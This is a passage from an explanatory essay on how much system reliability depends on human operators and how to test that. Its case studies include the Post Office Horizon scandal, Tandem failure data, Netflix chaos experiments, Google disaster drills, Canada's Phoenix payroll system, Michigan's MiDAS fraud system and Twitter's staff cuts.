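Fujitsu's support staff discussed the faults openly among themselves. In February 2006 one of them, Anne Chambers, wrote that a problem had "been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Staff sometimes debated whether to tell the Post Office or the subpostmasters. Fraser concluded that Fujitsu had kept the extent of its powers secret, which led the Post Office to make misleading public statements.

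That only partly excuses the Post Office. In 2011 the auditors Ernst & Young had warned that the powerful support roles were poorly controlled. In July 2016 the chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a point-by-point report on a blogger's allegations about Horizon, and later that day a senior colleague told the staff to "stand down". The reason is unknown because the Post Office blacked out much of the email chain. The same month, the board heard that the organisation's IT was "not fit for purpose", although this referred to IT in general, not to errors in branch accounts.

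Fraser's judgment did not decide who at the Post Office knew what, or whether Horizon had caused any particular claimant's loss. A later public inquiry under the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams found that a number of senior and junior employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, as Payne (2025) reported in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*.

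### The human cost and the inquiry

Williams published the first volume of the inquiry's report in July 2025. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, prosecutors brought cases against about 1,000 people, all but 50 to 60 of whom were convicted, and some 236 went to prison. Thousands more wrongly lost their contracts or faced suspension. Payne reports that 59 people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide, that ten of them had attempted it, and that Williams saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what they went through. NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* reports that Martin Griffiths, a subpostmaster named in the volume, took his own life in 2013 after being falsely accused of stealing £100,000.

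The redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The government has also announced an independent investigation into software that branches used before Horizon.

The inquiry has not yet published its final volume, which may assign blame. *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, UA.News' summary of a BBC report, gives early 2027 as the expected date. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that the police are concentrating on 15 suspects and have interviewed 12 of them under caution. The police are still preparing the files that prosecutors will use to decide whether to bring charges. Earlier in 2026 the officer in charge, Stephen Clayman,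 said that the team, which has 135 investigators, would need 210 to have the files ready by late 2027 or early 2028.

### Products sold as automatic

The Post Office denied that its software needed much correcting. Some companies have instead been accused of having people do the work their software was supposed to do, and the evidence varies in strength. Presto, the drive-through company, settled a case in which a regulator set out formal findings. Most of what is publicly known about the shopping app Nate comes from an indictment, and prosecutors still have to prove its allegations.

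In a passage of the indictment quoted by GMA Network, prosecutors say that Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, justified keeping the automation figures secret by calling them a "trade secret". Nate also built bots, which prosecutors say it used alongside the human workers, so the claim that its automation rate was effectively zero does not mean that it had no automation at all. In 2022, three years before the charges, the technology news site The Information reported on Nate's use of human labour (Fortune, 2025).

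The US securities regulator has also brought a civil case against Saniger. Holland & Knight (2025) reported in July 2025 that the regulator had not managed to serve him with the complaint, apparently because he lived in Spain, and that the indictment was the only filing in the criminal case. He has since pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges.

Amazon's Just Walk Out uses cameras and sensors to work out what shoppers have taken, so they can leave without stopping at a till. In April 2024 The Information reported that more than 1,000 people in India had worked on it, and that about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022 needed human review. Amazon called this inaccurate. It said the workers mainly labelled video to train the software, and checked only the small minority of shopping visits in which the software could not be sure what the customer had taken.

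The two accounts may partly describe different dates, since The Information's figure was for 2022 and Amazon replied two years later. They may also measure different things. The Information's figure, even if right, is the share of sales that people reviewed, not the share they corrected. Suppose reviewers look at 700 of every 1,000 sales and change the bill in 30 of them. Most sales then involve a person, but the software alone would have got at least 97% of all the bills right, provided that the reviewers missed nothing and the other 300 bills were correct. The same problem applies to remote help for driverless cars, because a car may request advice that it turns out not to need. Readers could work out the software's error rate only if Amazon published how often reviewers changed the bill and how often unreviewed bills were wrong.

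## How much reliability comes from people, and how can it be tested?

Even if Amazon published how often its reviewers changed a bill, the figure would not show how often they made a correct bill wrong. People who maintain a system also cause failures in it. They mistype commands, unplug the wrong part, or make a change to one machine that spreads to several hundred.

The relation between faults and visible failures needs another term for this. Let h be the number of visible failures that people cause in a month, and let F now count only the faults that would occur without them. Then

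visible failures = F(1 − c) + h

Without people, c and h are both zero, so visible failures equal F. People therefore improve reliability only if they prevent more failures (cF) than they cause (h). Two invented teams, each looking after a system with 1,000 faults a month, show both outcomes.

| | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (c) | 99% | 20% |
| Faults that people miss, F(1 − c) | 10 | 800 |
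| Failures that people cause (h) | 5 | 300 |
| Visible failures with people | 15 | 1,100 |
| Visible failures without people | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The careless team is worse than no team, but it causes a smaller share of its failures (300 of 1,100, or 27%) than the careful team does (5 of 15, or 33%). If the careful team raised its catch rate to 99.9%, it would have six failures a month, five of which it caused. The share of failures that people cause rises as they get better at catching other faults, so sorting failures by cause cannot show whether a system would do better without them.

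### The Tandem study

The best-known figure of this kind comes from Tandem Computers, which sold machines with duplicated parts to customers who needed them to run without interruption. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, analysed seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 Tandem systems. Customers had reported 166 failures, of which 107 remained after Gray excluded the recurring problems of new products and failures of unduplicated discs. System administration, which included operation, configuration and maintenance, accounted for 42% of these, and software for 25%.

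The 42% could be too high or too low. If a system failed during maintenance, Gray attributed the failure to maintenance, usually on circumstantial evidence, so he probably blamed people for some coincidental failures. But interviews with customers suggested that only about half of all failures were reported to Tandem, and Gray suspected that operators were less likely to report failures they had caused.

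Even a more precise figure would not support removing the staff. Gray estimates that administrators made a critical mistake about once in 31 years of a system's operation, and credits maintenance on running systems with increasing their availability about a hundredfold.

Tandem's discs show how much reliability can depend on maintenance. The systems kept data on pairs of discs, each rated for at least 10,000 hours between failures. In Gray's sample, a pair failed only about once in five million hours, or 570 years, because somebody replaced the first broken disc before the second one broke. If nobody had, a pair with the minimum rating would have lasted about 15,000 hours on average, or less than two years (5,000 hours until either disc failed, then another 10,000 until the other did). The study of failures doesn't list the discs that somebody replaced in time.

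Gray's main advice was to build systems that configure themselves and need little maintenance, which is a sensible way to reduce h. But Gray also described a difficulty with leaving systems alone. Although maintenance caused a third of the 107 failures, another Tandem study had found that many outages came from known bugs for which nobody had installed the available fix. Avoiding changes therefore lowers h but leaves F higher than necessary.

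### Counting interventions

Aviation has a similar figure. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, note that analysts implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, and that others have used this to argue for aircraft with few pilots or none. The 80% figure is too high as an estimate of h because investigators may list human error when a part fails and the crew handles it badly. In the terms used here, that crew failed to catch a fault but did not cause it.

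Holbrook and colleagues contrast that number with the 20% of flights on which, they say, crews have to intervene in an aircraft malfunction. They took the 20% from a working group's report, published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The working group relied on audits in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and note what threatens the flight and how the crew responds. It made a slightly weaker claim, that malfunctions were "a threat" on 20% of normal flights, and did not say how many were serious. For bad weather, which was a threat on almost 60% of flights, it stated that the audits did not distinguish levels of threat.

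A NASA team took the calculation further in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), published in the magazine of ALPA, a pilots' union that campaigns against smaller crews. Between 2007 and 2016, jets worldwide made about 629,000 successful flights for every accident. If crews dealt with a malfunction on a fifth of those flights, they did so about 126,000 times per accident. If human error contributed to 80% of accidents, crews dealt with a malfunction about 157,000 times for each accident involving human error.

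The NASA team presents these as 157,000 occasions on which pilots kept a flight safe. Nobody knows how many of the flights would otherwise have crashed, and many would surely have landed normally with a minor part out of order. The ratio is more useful as a break-even point. If more than one in 157,000 of these interventions prevents an accident, pilots prevent more accidents than they contribute to. That rate is very low, and pilots almost certainly exceed it. The working group lists several flights on which crews dealt with failures that no checklist covered, and crews handle more than malfunctions.

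But the NASA figure compares pilots with an empty cockpit in today's aircraft, which hardly anyone is proposing. A designer who wants to replace one of the pilots with software needs to know how often each would catch failures and how often each would cause them, which the figure doesn't show.

The most direct attempt to count human intervention in software comes from the VOID, a database of public incident reports. Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, searched more than 10,000 reports for words such as "automated", "load balancer" and "self-healing". The search found 459 reports, and 189 remained after a first round of coding. People had to intervene to resolve 75% of these incidents. The VOID (2024) adds that automation often had several roles in the same incident, and sometimes made things worse by flooding a struggling service with repeated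 requests or by making it harder to get the logs that engineers needed.

This is good evidence that when automation is involved in an incident, people usually have to help end it. It is weak evidence of how often automation needs help in general, because a fault that automation fixes by itself seldom becomes an incident. Suppose automation handles 9,900 of every 10,000 faults alone, and the other 100 become incidents, 75 of which people have to resolve. People are then necessary for fewer than one fault in a hundred. If automation instead handled only 100 faults alone, and people had to resolve 7,425 of the 9,900 incidents, a study of incident reports would still find that people were necessary in 75% of incidents.

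The database also leaves out most of the faults that people caught early. InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*, which covers an earlier edition of the VOID's work, reports that the researchers found few *near misses* in it, meaning incidents that needed intervention but had no noticeable effect on customers. The researchers suggest that near misses are harder to detect, that firms often do not start their formal incident process for them, and that publishing them can look bad. The database therefore under-represents successes by both machines and people, and nobody knows which it under-represents more. The 75% may also be slightly low for the incidents it covers, since engineers writing for the public may not mention every manual step.

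### Estimating what would have happened

All these figures lack a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had stepped in. A log of interventions is the first step towards one, but only if it records more than the fact that someone intervened. Fujitsu counted 2,175 uses of a powerful support role on Horizon but could not tell the court how many had changed a branch's accounts. A useful entry records the warning the operator saw, what they did, and what they expected to happen if they did nothing. Operators should write it before they know the outcome.

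Reviewers can then classify the entries by what would probably have followed. Suppose a team logs 1,000 interventions in a month.

| Reviewers' judgement | Interventions |
|---|---|
| Prevented a visible failure | 300 |
| The problem would have cleared without help | 500 |
| Caused a visible failure | 50 |
| Cannot tell | 150 |

Suppose also that 20 faults got past everyone, so users saw 70 failures. Without the team they would have seen at least 320 (the 300 prevented and the 20 missed) and at most 470, if every doubtful case was a real save. The catch rate is therefore between 94% and 96%. A manager who treated every intervention as a save would have predicted 1,020 failures, more than twice the upper estimate. Counting the 150 doubtful cases as saves raises the catch rate by only about two percentage points, but it raises the number of failures to expect if the team leaves by almost half.

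The classification depends on judgement, and operators may overrate how often they prevented a failure. It helps to have two reviewers judge each entry separately, at least one of them from outside the team, and to look at similar cases in which nobody intervened. In the audits of airline flights, some aircraft made an *unstabilised approach*, meaning that they were, for example, too fast or too high shortly before landing. Crews are normally supposed to climb away and try again, but only 3% did. Another 87% landed safely within all limits, and 10% landed safely but exceeded some limit, for example by touching down too far along the runway. If all the crews had climbed away and logged an averted accident, the log would have been wrong in nearly every case.

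Climbing away had its own hazards, since 98% of the crews who did it exceeded a limit such as the maximum speed for the flaps. An observer therefore cannot treat the number of interventions as the number of accidents prevented, even when the rules called for every intervention. The rule may still be a good one, because the crews who broke off may have had the worst approaches, and a danger that kills people once in 100,000 landings would not be visible in these percentages.

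Before new software takes over work from people, its owner can also run it in parallel with them, giving it the same cases but not using its answers. A payroll office could calculate every salary both ways for several months and investigate each difference. The software has to receive the data as it first arrives. If clerks correct the timesheets first, the software will look better than it is. Parallel running also cannot show how the software's mistakes would affect later work. A wrong payment in March, for example, could upset the tax calculation in April.

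### Withholding help from a few cases

The surest way to find out what happens without human help is to withhold it from randomly chosen cases and compare them with the rest. Netflix does something close to this with parts of its software. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the company's platform for *chaos engineering*, the practice of deliberately causing faults in a live system to find its weaknesses.

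One of their examples is the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. Videos should still play without it. To test this, the platform picks 1% of active users at random and makes their requests to the service fail. It picks another 1% as a control group and gives each group its own small set of servers. If the first group starts about as many videos as the second, the software can run without the service.

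To limit the damage, Netflix runs experiments only on weekdays from nine to five, when engineers are at work. Together, the experiments may affect no more than 5% of the traffic in any of the company's three server regions. The platform stops an experiment early if customers are suffering too much. Netflix's ordinary monitoring ran about five minutes behind, too slow to catch this in time, so the team set up a separate count of successful and failed video starts that updates every second.

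The experiments revealed several time limits that engineers had set wrongly, and some services that mattered more to the business than their owners had thought. In one experiment, the platform delayed a service's replies by about 900 milliseconds. The program waiting for those replies had a limited number of threads, each able to handle one request at a time. The time limit for a reply was so long that every thread ended up waiting, and the program began rejecting new requests. A shorter time limit fixed the problem. Basiri and colleagues do not estimate how many outages such repairs have prevented.

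They acknowledge the platform's limits. It could imitate only one kind of error at each point. In one case an experiment showed that Netflix could cope when a certain service returned errors, but in a later real incident the service's machines were all missing from the directory that other programs used to find them. A fault that affects only one brand of television may also go unnoticed in the overall figures. Whenever an automatic experiment seemed to have found a weakness, a member of the team had to check by hand whether it was real, which was slow and tedious.

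These experiments remove a piece of software while the engineers stay on hand, so they test how well the rest of the software runs without it, not what the engineers contribute. But the same design would work for people. Operators could leave a random 1% of cases alone for a month.

For the careful team in the first table, about 10 faults would fall in that 1%, and all 10 would become visible. With the team's help, the same cases would produce 0.15 visible failures on average. The difference would be easy to see, and the trial would raise the month's visible failures only from 15 to about 25.

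For the careless team, the expected numbers are 10 failures without help and 11 with it, a difference that chance would easily hide. Detecting it reliably would take about seven years if 1% of cases went without help, but only a little over three months if half did. A small trial can therefore quickly show that a valuable team is worth keeping, but an organisation that suspects its operators of doing more harm than good needs a much larger one.

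The method cannot be used for many interventions, because a failing database or a bad installation affects everyone who depends on it, so help cannot be withheld from only 1% of users. A small trial is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If 3,000 cases go without help and none ends badly, the true rate of bad endings could still be as high as one in 1,000. Where a single failure could kill people, an organisation cannot ethically run the trial in real operation.

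NASA and the FAA used a simulator to study what happens with fewer pilots. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues note in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* that there is little or no quantitative data on how many accidents crews avert. They recruited 18 two-person crews from five airlines to fly a realistic Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque. On 18 of the flights, a leak disabled one of the aircraft's hydraulic systems shortly before the descent. Six of these flights had both pilots on duty, and six had a single pilot. The other six began with the captain resting, unable to see or hear the cockpit, and the captain returned two minutes after the warning.

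All 18 flights landed safely. When only one pilot was at the controls as the leak began, starting the right checklist took about three times as long. For the crews with a resting captain, much of the extra time came from the two-minute delay the researchers had imposed. Once pilots had started the checklist, the time they took to finish it did not differ significantly.

The clearest signs of danger came in two of the single-pilot flights. One pilot, busy with the failure, selected the wrong autopilot mode and lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before noticing. Another worked through the checklist while nobody was actively flying, and the aircraft descended 12,000 feet over almost ten minutes before the pilot switched on the autopilot that still worked. Air traffic control had already cleared the descent, but the pilot had not expected it.

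Six safe landings by single pilots are weak evidence that one pilot is enough. Even if 39% of such flights ended in an accident, six in a row would end safely about one time in twenty. The trial is more informative about how much attention the pilots had to spare. Two of the six single pilots had too little to keep track of the aircraft, a problem that an organisation would miss if it counted only the outcomes of a small trial.

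### Drills without the experts

Google has tested the loss of people more directly. Since 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, its engineers have run disaster drills, deliberately breaking important systems and business processes. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an insider account of the drills, explains that the organisers prevent key staff, experts and leaders from taking part, so the others have to manage without them.

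In one drill, the organisers simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View by shutting down a data centre and disconnecting the headquarters. Disconnecting the headquarters cut off services that some teams had tried to keep running by moving them to their own workstations. Losing the data centre also broke the systems that check people's identity, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Offices elsewhere had the expertise to take over emergency duty, but the system for redirecting alarms to them was also down. A system for tracking approvals moved successfully to another site but was useless there, because everyone who could approve anything or appoint substitutes was in Mountain View.

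Google also had a written plan for emergency communication. In the first drill, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and the organisers discovered that the line could take only 40 callers. During another call, somebody put the line on hold, which played hold music to everyone else.

In a simulated power cut, a data centre needed to buy a large amount of diesel without its usual approvers. The staff did not know where to find the emergency spending procedure, but they found an employee willing to put a six-figure sum on a personal credit card. An observer who recorded only whether the generators would have kept running could have marked this as a success, although it depended on one employee's willingness and credit limit.

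These are Google's own accounts of its programme, and they give no catch rate. Hundreds of engineers take part in the drills and can step in, so the drills probably understate the effects of a real disaster. The accounts are still some of the best published evidence on which people an organisation depends on without knowing it. Google would not have learned from its uptime figures that nobody outside Mountain View could approve anything.

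Google's drills have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost the company revenue. Staff from several departments review each test beforehand, every test must have a plan for undoing it, and staff in a command centre monitor all the tests in progress. A team that already knows its service would not survive a test can declare the service failed and fix it without causing an outage, but a team cannot declare in advance that its service would pass.

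### Withdrawing people in stages

A well-tested way to make a risky change to software is to apply it to a small part of the system first. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a change to YouTube's caching, the temporary storage of data that people request often. The engineers were "pretty sure" it would do no harm and applied it everywhere at once, and YouTube went down for 13 minutes. Google recommends releasing changes gradually and having a "Big Red Button", a simple action that undoes whatever caused the trouble.

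An organisation can withdraw people in the same way, but removing them one at a time can give false reassurance. Suppose ten operators can each correct 100 faults a month and the system produces 700. The first three departures have no visible effect because the remaining seven operators can just keep up, so a manager might reasonably conclude that the operators were not doing much. After the fourth departure, 100 faults a month go uncorrected.

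A safer test keeps the whole team but withdraws its help from a growing share of cases. Operators might leave 1% of cases alone, then 5%, then 25%. Even the first step shows how those cases fare with no help at all. The manager should decide beforehand what failure rate will stop the test, and each stage should last long enough to include a difficult period, such as the end of the tax year for a payroll system. Work on shared equipment cannot be divided into cases, so the manager can instead adapt Google's drills by making one expert unavailable for a week. That expert should remain on the staff and be reachable if something goes badly wrong.

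A staffing change is harder to reverse than a software change. Engineers can restore last week's program in minutes, but former operators find other jobs, lose their access to the system and forget how it works. If the careful team left and it took three months to replace them, users would see nearly 3,000 extra failures before the new people started, and more while they learned. So the organisation needs to keep the old team employed and keep their skills current until the new arrangement has passed its trial. Canada's government instead cut experienced pay staff before it introduced its Phoenix payroll system.

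## What has happened when experienced staff were removed?

Canada's federal departments used to employ about 2,000 *pay advisors*, specialists who processed pay, advised employees and corrected errors. They did many steps by hand because their computer system was 40 years old. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), by early 2016 the government had cut about 1,200 of these posts in the 46 departments whose pay it was moving to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The centre had 460 advisors and 90 support staff. In February and April 2016, the government replaced the old system with Phoenix, a commercial payroll program that IBM had helped adapt to more than 80,000 pay rules. The government expected to save about $70 million a year.

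### Phoenix

Most of the savings depended on each advisor doing far more work. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), each advisor handled the pay files of 184 employees on average before the move. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department responsible, expected this to rise to 200 at Miramichi and then to 400 with Phoenix. By July 2015, with the old software still running, the department knew that advisors at Miramichi were handling only about 150 each. Many experienced advisors had not moved there, and their replacements were new to the job.

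At 150 files each, 460 advisors could handle 69,000 files, but the centre already had 92,000. The department did not hire more advisors or reduce their workload, and it then transferred another 92,000 files.

The backlog of *pay requests*, which range from a change of address to a demand to correct an underpayment, grew as follows.

| Date | Outstanding requests | Average monthly rise since the previous date |
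|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2015 (hiring at Miramichi complete) | 41,774 | |
| 31 January 2016 (just before Phoenix) | 95,589 | 4,500 |
| 30 April 2016 (all departments on Phoenix) | 206,223 | 36,900 |
| 30 June 2017 | 494,534 | 20,600 |

Phoenix cannot have caused the rise in the first year, because it was not yet running. Lost experience probably caused much of the rise, but not all of it, because departments were still sending files to Miramichi that year and some of the requests that came with them must already have been waiting. In two months of 2015, the centre also cleared more requests than it received. So the change of staff was enough to make the backlog grow, but fairly slowly.

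After the launch the backlog grew about five times as fast as before, by an average of 23,500 requests a month. Understaffing might have produced a jump of this size even if Phoenix had been no worse than the old system. The number of files beyond what the centre could handle also rose fivefold, from 23,000 before the second transfer to 115,000 afterwards. This is a crude calculation, since a backlog need not grow in proportion to the excess files, and the government opened temporary pay offices that should have slowed it. Still, the before-and-after figures can't show how much of the damage came from Phoenix itself.

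Plenty of other evidence shows that Phoenix was a bad system. IBM had priced the project at $274 million when the approved budget was $155 million, so the executives running it removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay changes. The Auditor General of Canada checked 111 of the functions that advisors needed and found that 30 were missing at launch. A fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them. After the launch, the department discovered that entering some kinds of data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors, so it locked advisors out of parts of the system for about five of every ten working days.

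Each of these faults made more work for the advisors or left them less time to do it. The staff cuts and the bad software made each other's effects worse, so it may not be meaningful to ask how much of the backlog each caused. A missing function does limited harm if enough experienced people can do the calculation by hand, as they had done for decades.

The best comparison would be with the other 55 departments, which kept about 800 advisors and received the same software, but nobody had complete figures for their outstanding requests. The two such departments that the auditors examined also had serious trouble getting accurate information into Phoenix on time, so keeping the advisors did not solve everything. The published error rates cover all departments together. In April 2016, 30% of sampled employees had a pay error, which could be a wrong amount or a delay. A year later, 51% did. By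 June 2017, the government owed 51,000 employees $228 million, and 59,000 employees owed it $295 million.

Phoenix also weakened a check that didn't involve the advisors. Departments were supposed to review each payment before it went out, but their access to Phoenix was restricted, so they often had to do this in the evening or at the weekend, and sometimes they couldn't do it at all. Any error they missed added a new request to the queue.

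### What the pay advisors knew

The government commissioned a consulting firm, Goss Gilroy, to find out what had gone wrong. The firm's study, *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2018), draws on almost 40 interviews and eight workshops with more than 100 people. Most of them admitted that "very few people (other than compensation advisors)" had understood how complex it was to pay everyone correctly. Some of the project's executives had dismissed concerns by saying they were just "replacing a giant calculator".

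The advisors' accounts may be biased, because people remember their doubts more clearly after a failure and the advisors had an interest in showing that their work was difficult. But the drop from 184 files to 150 supports their accounts, because the department measured it before the launch, with the old software. The consultants also heard that a newcomer could take several years to grasp the work. The old advisors had no formal way to pass on what they knew before their posts disappeared.

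The government lost many of the advisors earlier than it had planned. In October 2014 it notified more than 700 advisors that they would lose their jobs in April 2016. Many looked for other work, so departments ran short of staff well before the launch, and the advisors' unfinished work passed to Miramichi.

The notices also made it harder to postpone Phoenix. Delaying the job losses would have breached terms agreed with the unions, unless very senior officials obtained an exception. Meanwhile, the evidence against launching was growing. In June 2015 the executives cancelled a trial in one department because the software still had major defects. On 11 February 2016 the consultancy Gartner advised starting with a few departments with simple pay needs and running the old system in parallel. The executives did not consider this advice, and the first 34 departments switched to Phoenix on 24 February.

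The government could not have kept the old system for ever. The department had described it as "close to imminent collapse", and turnover among advisors was already high. But the government could have kept the advisors until the new system worked. If it had withdrawn them in stages and agreed beforehand when to stop, it would have had good reason to stop in July 2015.

The department took four months after the launch to recognise that it had a serious problem. At first it thought many of the errors came from staff who did not understand how to enter data. It was not tracking pay errors, and told the auditors that it could not be expected to because the causes were too varied.

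Nearly ten years later the backlog remains. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System*, a 2026 audit, counted 233,653 outstanding transactions on 30 September 2025, affecting 133,619 employees. Of these transactions, 155,217 were more than a year old, and about 7% of the total were more than six years old. If the audits counted in the same way, the total is less than half the 2017 figure but still more than twice the number just before Phoenix. The government is now preparing to replace Phoenix with Dayforce, at a preliminary cost of more than $4.2 billion. Dayforce will handle human resources as well as pay, and Phoenix would have needed replacing eventually, so most of that sum may not be a cost of the original mistake.

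### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency also cut its staff before automating. The Associated Press's *Michigan To Cut Staff At Unemployment Offices* reported 432 layoffs in 2012, which left about 800 employees. Of those who left, 177 were temporary workers hired during the recession. Agency officials blamed federal funding cuts. A year later the agency introduced MiDAS, a $47 million computer system that Bridge Michigan said in essence replaced human beings in judging fraud. The people laid off may not have been the ones who judged fraud cases, so the more important loss here was human judgement in individual decisions.

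According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with the wages their employers had reported. If an employer gave only a total for the quarter, MiDAS spread it evenly over the 13 weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in five weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, MiDAS would assign $500 in earnings to every week and flag the claim as possible fraud.

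MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire. Because the system looked back over six years of claims, many questionnaires went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking. MiDAS treated anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, as guilty of intentional fraud. Replying did not always help. One question asked why the person had believed they were entitled to benefits, and MiDAS treated the answer "I needed the money" as proof of fraud, even from someone who had just denied giving false information on purpose. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, with interest at 1% a month, and the agency could take it from tax refunds and wages.

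A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have an examiner review each of the system's proposed decisions. But the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* also quotes CSG's advice to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty too harsh. That reluctance probably let some cheats off, but it also protected people who had made honest mistakes. A manager counting fraud findings would have seen only that there were few, and not that honest people had been protected. Even CSG's proposed review favoured the system's decisions, since an examiner who disagreed with one would need a manager's approval.

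The agency later reviewed all unappealed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

| How the agency originally decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

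Many accounts, including Carr's (2024) *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, give an error rate of 93% for the automatic decisions. That figure comes from an earlier stage of the review, in January 2017, when the agency had checked only about half of the automatic cases (Associated Press, 2017).

The error rate in the table is roughly half as high for cases that investigators handled, but the two groups of cases were different to begin with. Federal monitors found that most of the automatic fraud findings they examined rested on an unanswered questionnaire. The review overturned every finding of that kind, whatever the person had done. If 73 of every 100 automatic findings were of this kind, and reviewers reversed 44% of the other 27, the overall rate would be 85%. Unanswered questionnaires could therefore explain the whole gap,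 with investigators no better than the computer on everything else. But if investigators received the harder cases, as they may have, the table understates how much they helped.

In most of the reversed cases, people still owed money because they had received benefits they were not entitled to, but they had not intended to commit fraud. The 85% is therefore the error rate for fraud accusations, and the error rate for overpayments must have been lower.

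It is unclear which cases were automatic. Each case passed through several stages, and either MiDAS or a member of staff could carry out any of them except creating the questionnaire. The agency once estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings might have been "auto-adjudicated", as the people suing it used the term. Computer decisions made up 64% of the cases in the final review.

The 44% is in some ways more worrying, because a person was involved in those cases and the agency still got nearly half of them wrong. Part of the reason is that staff could follow the same rules as MiDAS and so miss most of its errors. In one lawsuit, an examiner had opened the case by hand. A year later the agency found fraud because the claimant had not answered the online questionnaire, and demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. Staff could also be working from the same bad data as the computer.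 The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on cases with some staff involvement, attributed 72% of the reversals to wages averaged over a quarter.

The agency stopped making fraud decisions automatically in August 2015, after 22 months, and had trained staff make them again. Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies a computer had identified. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people. According to Carr, some of those accused had lost their homes or gone bankrupt by then.

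### Twitter

Elon Musk took over Twitter in October 2022. By the end of February 2023, the company had cut its staff from 7,500 to fewer than 2,000, according to a New York Times article that Techdirt quotes. Platformer's *How a single engineer brought down Twitter on Monday* reported in March 2023 that fewer than 550 full-time engineers remained. The company had not built anything new to replace the people it had lost.

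The staff cuts at Twitter looked like a test of the SNAFUcatchers forecast that platforms without their engineers would stop, "many in days, most in weeks, all within a year". Twitter, which Musk renamed X, was still running four years later.

That does not refute the forecast, because Twitter still had hundreds of engineers and the forecast was about platforms that nobody is looking after. It does count against a stronger claim that people could easily take from the forecast, that a large platform will collapse if it loses most of its engineers. The forecast may never get a proper test, because an owner who wants a platform to survive will not dismiss everyone who can repair it.

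Tejo explains in *Why Twitter Didn't Go Down* how one part of the site kept working. Tejo had been a site reliability engineer at Twitter for five years, keeping services running and automating that work. For four of those years, Tejo was the only such engineer on the team responsible for Twitter's caches, the servers that held frequently requested data. Most of the site's traffic went through them, including tweets, timelines and direct messages.

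When Tejo joined, replacing old servers meant working through a spreadsheet of their names. By the time Tejo left, software did most of this. If a group of caches needed 100 servers and one broke, a program called Mesos would usually detect the failure, and another, Aurora, would start a replacement elsewhere. The programs spread each group across many racks so that a broken switch or power supply would not disable too many servers at once. Other tools checked for faults that Mesos missed, such as failing discs, and automatically sent a technician a repair request. Caches that responded unusually slowly restarted automatically.

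Automation can also do damage quickly, as it did in the Apache incident. The cache team had guarded against this with a service that tracked how many caches were down. If too many had gone down in a short time, it refused any task that would take down another.

Twitter also had a lot of spare capacity. Tejo describes two data centres, each able to run the whole site alone, so neither normally ran above half capacity. A whole data centre failed only once in five years.

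As a result, the cache team received about one alert a week, almost never a critical one. Its engineers had lowered F, the underlying fault rate, so their work kept preventing failures after they left. This account comes from someone describing their own work, and other parts of Twitter may have been in a worse state. Even the cache needed people to replace broken hardware, and Tejo wondered whether those technicians were still there.

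The site did become less reliable. NetBlocks, which tracks internet outages, counted at least four widespread outages at Twitter in February 2023, compared with nine in all of 2022. If outages came at random at the 2022 rate, fewer than 1% of months would have four or more. Journalists presumably wrote about February because it was a bad month, which exaggerates the contrast, but the increase is still unlikely to be chance. Some of the 2022 outages came after Musk took over, so the rate before then was probably even lower.

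The best-documented outage happened on 6 March 2023. Twitter was ending free access to its API, the interface through which other programs use the site, and had assigned only one site reliability engineer to the project. An employee told Platformer that this engineer made a "bad configuration change". Links, images and many of the company's internal tools stopped working, and the problem took all morning to fix. Platformer counted it as at least the sixth high-profile outage of the year.

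Two of the February outages also began with an employee's mistake. One worker deleted data belonging to an anti-spam service, so users saw a message that they had posted too much that day and were blocked from posting more. Engineers took several hours to find the cause and restore the data from a backup. About a week later, another engineer released a change to a large share of users without first trying it on a small group, which was the usual practice.

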